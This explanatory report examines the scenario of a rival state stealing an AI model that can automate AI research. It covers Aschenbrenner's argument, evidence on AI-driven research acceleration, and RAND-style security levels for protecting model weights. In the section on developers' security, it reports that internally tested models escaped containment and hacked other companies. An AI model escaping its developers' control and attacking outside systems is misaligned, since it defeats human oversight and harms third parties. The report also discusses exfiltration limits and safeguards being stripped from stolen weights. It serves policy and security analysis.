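# Theft of an AI model that can automate AI research, and its effect on the US–China race

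## The scenario and the argument behind it

In one scenario from the debate over artificial intelligence and national security, an American company trains an AI model that can do the work of the company's research staff. A rival state, usually China, steals a copy before the company has used the model much, and uses the copy to build better models. The American lead shrinks or disappears, both countries rush, and neither has time to check whether the systems it is building are safe.

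Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this scenario in Situational Awareness, his June 2024 series of essays on where AI was heading. He called it perhaps the one "that most keeps me up at night". In his version, China or another adversary steals the model "on the cusp of an intelligence explosion", the point at which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. He wrote that the United States would lose any lead it had, along with the margin for making sure that superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) is safe.

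Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than the people overseeing them. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his own account, reported in The New Atlantis's *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company saw that as a leak. He launched an investment fund alongside the essays and still runs it. In July 2026 the fund lost money on AI stock bets made with borrowed money, and it sold most of its public holdings to the trading firm Citadel. According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, it still manages more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence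 in 2028’*, describes a letter of 24 November that reports a 65% loss for the third quarter. His views have not softened, and according to the headline he expects superintelligence in 2028.

### What a thief would take

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. At first, these numbers produce gibberish. Training adjusts them gradually, using an enormous number of examples, until the model gives good answers. Training is the expensive part, and the final numbers are stored in a file. To run the model, a computer loads this file and does arithmetic on the numbers and the user's input. It doesn't need the people or machines that trained the model.

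A model's weights can be copied like any other file, and a thief who has them doesn't need to train the model. The owner keeps the original and loses only exclusive use of it. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. If anything, the comparison understates what a thief gains, because a bomb explodes once, while a thief can run as many copies of a model as there are chips to run them on. But it overstates how ready the weights are to use, since they can't run without compute (chips and time on them), which is the one thing the thief has to supply.

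Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that a company uses to train its models. A thief who has these secrets but not the weights must still pay for a training run and complete it successfully. Stealing only the weights provides a finished model, but not the methods for training the next one.

Aschenbrenner worried about both, but in 2024 he thought the secrets were the more urgent problem. He estimated that better methods had been cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and American companies had stopped publishing their advances. After several years, he thought, the unpublished methods could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls made chips perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese companies. The secrets were also harder to contain, because thousands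 of people had access to the important ones and he thought the core of a recipe could be explained in an hour's phone call.

### Why the moment of the theft matters

He had a different timetable for the weights. He wrote that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, would not do much for China without the recipe behind it. GPT-4 could answer questions and write passages of code, but it could not design its own successor. A country that stole it would have had one good model, soon out of date, and would still have depended on its own researchers for the next one.

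A thief who steals a model that can do AI research, unlike one who steals an ordinary model, can use it to work out the methods they failed to steal and then to discover new ones. Stealing the weights therefore gives the thief most of what stealing the developer's secrets would, including the means to build later models.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine that surpassed every human being at every intellectual activity could also design a better machine, and the better one could do the same again. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that AI need only automate AI research, which requires no robots or biology laboratories because people do it entirely at a computer. They read the literature, think up ideas, test them in experiments, interpret the results and start over.

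He expected the industry to have tens of millions of advanced AI chips by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (fragments of words) a minute, those chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company in 2024. That is several hundred thousand times the research effort, which he rounded to a million. He claimed only a tenfold speed-up, since the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of compute for their experiments. Ten years of progress at half an order of magnitude a year comes to five orders of magnitude, so one year at ten times the pace would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 100,000. He likened this to the jump from GPT-2, which he rated at a preschooler's level, to GPT-4, which he rated at a smart high schooler's.

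Copying also lets a company add researchers without training each one, as it must with people, because it can teach one copy of a model and then duplicate it. Tom Davidson, who studies this scenario at the non-profit Forethought Research, told Transformer in *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may be only in the "double digits". The article compares the change to going from a single family working on AI to a city the size of New York.

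Aschenbrenner conceded several obstacles, of which he considered limited compute for experiments the most important. He also thought the last tenth of a researcher's job might be much harder to automate than the rest, which could delay the tenfold speed-up by a couple of years, to 2028. Another obstacle is that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The objection he found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why, if more research effort speeds up progress, the tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers in universities contribute so little to the progress of the leading companies.

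The theft does the most damage in a fairly short period, when the model is just good enough to do research and the leader has not yet gained much from it, which is why he placed the theft "on the cusp". A copy taken a few years too early cannot do research, and one taken too late is of a model that the leader has already surpassed. Once research is ten times faster, a thief who arrives one month late has missed what would have been ten months of progress at the old pace.

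### The five premises

Aschenbrenner did not number the steps of his argument. Laid out in order, it has five premises:

1. A model that can automate AI research will arrive and will speed up AI progress sharply.
2. A rival state could steal that model's weights, and would.
3. The stolen copy replaces the researchers whom the rival lacks.
4. The rival has the chips to run the copy, and the time to use it before the leader pulls away.
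5. A leader that loses its lead, or fears losing it, cuts safety steps, meaning the testing, alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), oversight and deliberate delay that keep a powerful model from causing harm.

The arithmetic above supports the first claim. On the second, Aschenbrenner judged security at the leading laboratories to be about that of a start-up, far below the top of the five-level scale that the research organisation RAND had drawn up for protecting weights. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably get the weights if it made them its first priority, even after a private company had done everything in its power to stop it. Only something like a government project would bring the odds down to single digits. His claim that China would steal the weights was a forecast, because he did not think its leadership had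 yet grasped what was at stake. He called this the "saving grace" of the situation in 2024 and did not expect it to last.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which Aschenbrenner discusses least. He thought that Western companies had much of the key talent and that Chinese companies had produced none of the key breakthroughs of recent years. A stolen automated researcher would make this shortage of talent irrelevant, because the model could do the research itself. In a note to the chapter on China in Situational Awareness, he takes up a related objection, that stolen secrets are useless without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents leave out. He answered that Chinese engineers already had the skill needed for large training runs, and that the recipe they lacked was easy to pass on. He was writing about stolen methods, so whether his answer also holds for a stolen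 model is a separate question.

He argued that China could already manufacture chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and that Huawei's best AI chip gave two to three times less performance for the money than an equivalent Nvidia one, which he regarded as only a nuisance. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit on the very largest data centres, and China had the advantage there because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He wrote that China could use the weights "immediately" and might then go faster than the United States by taking less care. This assumes that China would need no time to learn to run the model or adapt it to different chips and software.

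The fifth premise is that China might skip precautions to get ahead, and the United States would then have to race as well to avoid Chinese dominance. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of years rather than months because a leader can give up part of it, for instance by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion to do more alignment research.

The rival catches up in this way only if the first four premises are all true, which can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that the rival catches up this way is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The fifth premise does not depend on the first four in the same way. A government that believes them may cut its safety steps out of fear, even if the weights were never stolen or the thief could have done little with them.

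People who accept these premises can still disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories locked down quickly, with the government's help, so that the United States could keep its lead and use it well. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) tells nearly the same story but concludes that it makes no sense to let the companies push the frontier forward at all until they can withstand a state's hackers. In other work, the theft is a turning point in a longer forecast, most prominently in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

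### Early criticism

Many readers in 2024 rejected the first step of the argument. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, Axios wrote that his view of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most knowledge work) was a minority one in the industry. It added that, as an AI investor, he was "not a disinterested party".

In August 2024, Trent Kannegieter argued at greater length in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the prediction of such AI by 2027 rested on several "load-bearing leaps of faith". Aschenbrenner assumed that models can reason, that a shortage of good training data would not hold them up, and that researchers would stop them from inventing facts. Kannegieter thought the evidence suggested that models could not reason, and he saw no solution in sight to the other two problems. He noted that the best model scored 43% on a set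 of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%, and that GPT-4 could not reliably do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like theirs would be automated by 2060.

Those scores are from 2024 models, and the forecasts he was attacking have since proved fairly accurate. In a New Yorker passage that Varun quotes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), the journalist Stephen Witt lists four of them as having come true, though none concerns the theft of a model that can automate AI research. The four are spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the American defence budget, trouble for traditional software firms, AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks, and Chinese spies targeting AI companies.

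Kannegieter's second complaint does not depend on test scores. He argued that leaders who believe a contest for superintelligence is existential and will be settled in the next few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything to win the AI race". He had in mind the red scares and the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. He meant this as a reason to distrust Aschenbrenner's argument, but his claim is also quite close to the fifth premise.

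## When a model can do the work of AI researchers

The first premise, that AI would take over AI research and speed it up sharply, was a forecast when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research, at least at Anthropic, though outsiders can only estimate by how much. It is still uncertain how far the models are from doing that research without people.

### Thresholds that are easy to confuse

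"Automating AI research" can mean several things, the most modest of which is faster coding. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its code base as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean eight times the research. Thomas Kwa estimated the effect on research output in a July analysis published by METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher. Other versions of the calculation gave between 2.3 and 2.9. The true figure may be lower, because AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, and because people ask for a lot of barely useful code when it takes little effort to produce. Kwa added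 that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls a later threshold the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful at that point, but the company would lose more by giving up the AI. The definition covers only engineering, so an Automated Coder might be able to build any experiment people asked for and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run.

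A tenfold increase in research labour means ten times as much work gets done, whether people or models do it. A company could reach it while still needing all its researchers.

The AI Futures Project's next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. It also forecasts a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* sets a very demanding standard for full automation of research. A company must be able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts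 to 900 times as much thinking.

### Why ten times the labour is not ten times the progress

A model that lets researchers do ten times as much work makes AI progress perhaps twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress.

AI models improve because companies train them with more compute and researchers find better methods. Forethought assumes that each accounts for about half of recent progress. AI help makes methods improve faster but does not by itself supply more chips. If methods improve three times as fast while compute grows at its old rate, overall progress is twice as fast, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Cotra estimates that methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share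 of it.

Finding better methods takes compute as well as labour, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so with compute fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labour. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. The labour needed then grows, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, researchers would need to work about ten times as fast to keep it going.

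Under the same assumptions, ten times the labour makes methods improve about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10). Overall progress is then about 2.1 times as fast as with human researchers alone, a ratio known as the progress multiplier. For a progress multiplier of 10, methods would have to improve 19 times as fast, which takes 361 times the labour, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Aschenbrenner assumed much steeper diminishing returns, with a millionfold increase in research effort producing a tenfold speed-up.

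Cotra describes a tenfold labour speed-up as roughly like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. She stresses that this is more than they would gain from nine extra colleagues each, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a speed-up by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

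Her figure is close to the roughly twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report from the company's internal models, and well above Kwa's estimate of two to three times for the spring. Part of the gap may be real improvement over the summer, but self-reports can also be too high, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. On Cotra's assumptions, Kwa's estimate would have given a progress multiplier of only 1.2 to 1.4.

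### When software progress feeds itself

A company that has automated its research can use better software to do more research. If it makes its models twice as efficient, it can run twice as many on the same chips. But the next improvement is usually harder to find, and the extra models may or may not make up for that.

Researchers usually express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent so far. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, so progress accelerates even without more chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest.

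Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes six months. Each doubling of efficiency then requires half a doubling of cumulative effort, which is growth by a factor of about 1.41, so each takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also gives the company twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes 1.41 / 2, or 0.71, times as long. The second doubling takes a little over four months and the third three.

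If r is 0.5, cumulative effort must double twice for efficiency to double once, so each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much work as the last. The number of researchers only doubles each time, so each efficiency doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes a year and the third takes two years.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
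|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | about 17 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | about 24 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | about 15½ years |

Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. At 1.2, progress accelerates gradually. If r is below 1, there could still be a large jump in progress when a company first automates its research, but the acceleration would then fade.

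These estimates are rough. Nobody has yet observed a company in which AI does all the research, and values of r taken from human research may not apply to research done by AI. Forethought itself describes *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* as necessarily speculative and its results as heavily dependent on guesswork. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum, reasonably worried that people would mistake the formality of the paper's model for evidence. At most, the estimates of r support the view that a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone is quite possible but far from certain.

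### What the models can do in tests

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals to attempt its tasks and times them. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

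The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's original analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months.

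A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can do 27 hours of an Anthropic researcher's work. The tasks are mostly self-contained, and a computer can check whether they were done successfully. The people METR times also start without prior context, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. A researcher's work depends on months of context and often has no clear test of success. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they did not know what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

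Models do much worse where the work calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, but the staff who scored these found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own everyday work and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included the two models that top Epoch's index of general capability.

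The way companies train their models probably explains much of this. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. As Newsroom America notes, it is harder to use on tasks where success is unclear or slow to judge, such as choosing a new research direction.

METR tested only public models, and the companies have better ones in-house. But the pattern of results suggests that models are strong at work a computer can check and weak at deciding what is worth doing. Such a model can make a good researcher many times more productive, but it can't replace one.

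### Whether progress is already faster

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

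The estimate relies on an internal index that combines many tests into one score. The score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the ratio of these rates at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. That could mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judged that the true ratio could be near 1.3 or near 3.

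METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

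Outsiders cannot check most of this, so only METR and Anthropic know how strong the case is. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with so much of the speed-up. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they rested on missing material, so this is better evidence than a company's own claim.

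The differences between the estimates also matter more than they seem to, because the labour needed rises with the square of the change in methods. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling overall progress requires up to nine times the labour. A progress multiplier of 1.4 requires about three times the labour, and Kwa's estimate for the spring would nearly cover that without any further improvement. So the public figures fit anything from a very good set of coding tools to a tenfold increase in research labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may be smaller in work whose results are harder to check.

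*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 models in the record, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. That is roughly seven times as fast, although the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

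overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on this measure, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the 2026 rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months.

The record shows that OpenAI's base models are improving much faster, but it does not show that AI is the cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once in a model of around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described that model similarly, and the loss starts to fall at about the same time. This explanation seems at least as likely as AI having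 caused the improvement. If gw is right, the loss curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas if AI is finding the improvements, the curve should stay steep or get steeper. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

The measure covers only pretraining, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable, because nearly all the gains came from later stages of training. Kaplan makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Broader indexes of capability have not broken from their trend as OpenAI's loss has. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*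 (2026), METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

### The forecasts

The study of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines considerably in a few months. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of its forecasters, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance at between 35% and 65% that an AI would arrive before 2028 that beats the top experts at virtually everything.

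They take METR's figures to imply a progress multiplier of 1.7 from AI alone, because progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

The group's methods give a range of dates. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue) in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs in which the multiplier reaches 1.7 in November 2026, has a median of February 2027. That median moves later when the runs must also match a multiplier of only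 1.2 in May.

Several methods agree on roughly 2027, but their agreement is less persuasive than it looks, because much of the data comes from Anthropic, and METR's study was the biggest single reason for the change. If the true ratio is nearer 1.4 than 2, most of the dates move later together. The forecasters say that they wrote quickly and could not reach firm conclusions about why their earlier model had been wrong. Still, each of their updates in 2026 has brought the dates forward, and AI models have kept improving faster than the updates predicted. It is now reasonable to plan for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 or 2028, though it is too early to count on one.

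### Which threshold matters for theft

The scenario requires a model at about the level of the Superhuman AI Researcher. The model doesn't have to beat the top experts in every field, because skill in law, for example, wouldn't help the thief build better AI. A model that only speeds up coding would make the thief's programmers faster, but the thief would still have to know what to build. A model that multiplies research labour tenfold would be much more useful, and might double the pace of a rival that had enough chips and good researchers to direct it. That would be a serious loss for the leader. But a rival short of researchers would have less labour to multiply, and Aschenbrenner's version of the scenario depends on the stolen copy making up for that shortage.

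Even then, the theft gives the rival an intelligence explosion of its own only if r is above 1. Otherwise the rival gets one large burst of progress, which then fades.

The public models of December 2026 do not meet this standard, because they fail at the judgement the thief would rely on them for. The companies' internal models are harder to assess, and the forecasts imply that one may meet the standard within a year or so.

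The developer might not notice when this happens. No company will remove its researchers to test whether it still needs them, so it has to rely on indirect measures, and Anthropic's experience suggests that even an easier threshold is hard to judge. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company was already past 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

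METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought it already had. People working from the same policy and much of the same data disagreed for months about whether a fairly well-defined threshold had been crossed.

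A rival can learn the general picture from public sources almost as soon as everyone else. One week after METR published its study, *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported the 1.9 figure, its confidence interval, the 80% guess and the new forecasts for 2027. Its headline says that a "super AI researcher" may arrive next year. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss record gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands, but decided that shared safety measures justified it. Public sources do not give the rival the detail that Anthropic removed, or a reliable account of what the newest internal model can do.

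The difficulty of telling when a model can do the work of AI researchers is a modest handicap for the rival, which needs to know only that this point is close and can learn that from the press. The developer has to have its security in place before a model reaches this point, but on this evidence it may not recognise that one has until some months afterwards.

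## Whether a state could steal the weights

The second premise is that a rival state could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and would choose to. Whether it could depends on security, but people use "theft" to describe several different things, most of which would not give a rival an automated researcher.

### Four things a rival can take

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things a rival needs to use a model once it has copied the weights. One is compute to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can also retrain the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards,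 many of which are in the weights. The owner can't see what happens to the copy or get it back.

Algorithmic secrets are worth less than a stolen model at first but possibly more later, because a better training method improves every model the thief trains from then on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this method before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but it could have made all its later models much more useful. It would have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to do so, and the scenario assumes that the rival is short of engineers.

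A rival can also collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The practice is not wrong in itself. Google makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April. A rival that distils an American model without permission improves its own model, but the result is usually still weaker than the original, because the answers show what the original does but don't reveal its weights. The rival also needs access to those answers, which it won't have if the developer uses its automated researcher only in-house.

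Finally, a rival might use the model without permission while the weights stay on the owner's computers. Until the owner noticed, the rival would get roughly what a paying customer gets. A few copies of an automated researcher would help somewhat, but the scenario requires many thousands running day and night, and the owner would find that many hard to miss on its own chips.

Only the weights give the rival an automated researcher that it controls and can immediately run in bulk. The alternatives to stealing them mostly help a rival that already has good researchers and a good model of its own.

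### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
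| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures are rough equivalents. A disgruntled employee has far less money than a criminal group but starts with access. Attackers at the top two levels also have advantages that money can't readily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The SL5 attacker has expertise years ahead of anything public.

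To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 kinds of attack and had the experts estimate how feasible each was for each attacker. Each level consists of the measures that should stop the attacks feasible for its attacker. The levels therefore rest on expert opinion, which nobody has tested against real thefts. The experts also agreed much less about states, the attackers that matter here, than about amateurs and criminals.

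Even SL5, RAND's highest security level, does not guarantee that the weights are safe. RAND says systems at the lower levels can "likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

A state can also try more than once. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. Suppose a company stops 90% of the operations aimed at it. If a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since several might fail for the same reason, and a company that catches one will probably improve its defences. But ten such operations would cost at most $100 million, less than the cost of developing a leading model. A state that understood the value of an automated researcher would also be very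 unlikely to limit itself to standard operations.

### Where the developers stand

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their weights at SL2 in December 2024 and that Google might be at SL3. Dean considered insiders a large part of the problem, assuming that about 1,000 employees worked with the weights in their daily research. Dean expected the leading American companies to reach SL3 in 2026, once their models were useful enough in AI research to justify the effort.

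According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, some developers commit to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which matches RAND's description of Security Level 3 (SL3). Others have made no public security commitments. The report adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

A company's commitment to protect its weights doesn't prove that it has done so, and companies competing with each other have reasons to spend their money elsewhere. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied how seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, got companies to comply. They concluded that government-enforced standards had the best chance of producing defences that work against states, and that self-regulation would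 improve security only in some areas.

A more direct sign of weakness came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally escaped and hacked other companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Containing a model is a different problem from keeping spies out, but the defences overlap a good deal, and these failed without a foreign agency attacking them.

The leading developers are probably at about SL3, though this is an outsider's guess. A company at that level should be able to stop most criminals, but a state that made stealing the weights a priority would have a good chance of succeeding. An unnamed expert cited by Aschenbrenner held much the same view in 2024.

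### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published a first draft of a standard in March 2026, and thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, for their help. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D" as a primary use for the standard. They argue that a company at this stage gets more value from using its best model for research than from selling access to it.

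The draft requires a company to do its protected development on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights stay in enclaves that run only approved code. Each enclave is in a single building, which must meet the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material. Staff vetting has up to five grades, and two people must authorise critical operations on the protected models.

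Each enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave it, which should keep the weights in even if the other defences fail. The limit works because models are so large. Dean puts a leading model at about 2 terabytes, which would take about 63 years to leave at one kilobyte a second, but under eight months at 100 kilobytes a second.

The company still has to get useful work out of the enclave. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, one automated researcher produces about 7 bytes of text a second. If 10,000 of them sent out every thought, they would need about 70 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief using the whole channel would need about 11 months to copy the weights. So the limit seems workable for text, as long as the company is careful about how much it lets through. The limit is a much bigger obstacle to training one model across several sites, which involves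 moving huge amounts of data between them. The draft requires transfers above the limit to go on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may rule out such training.

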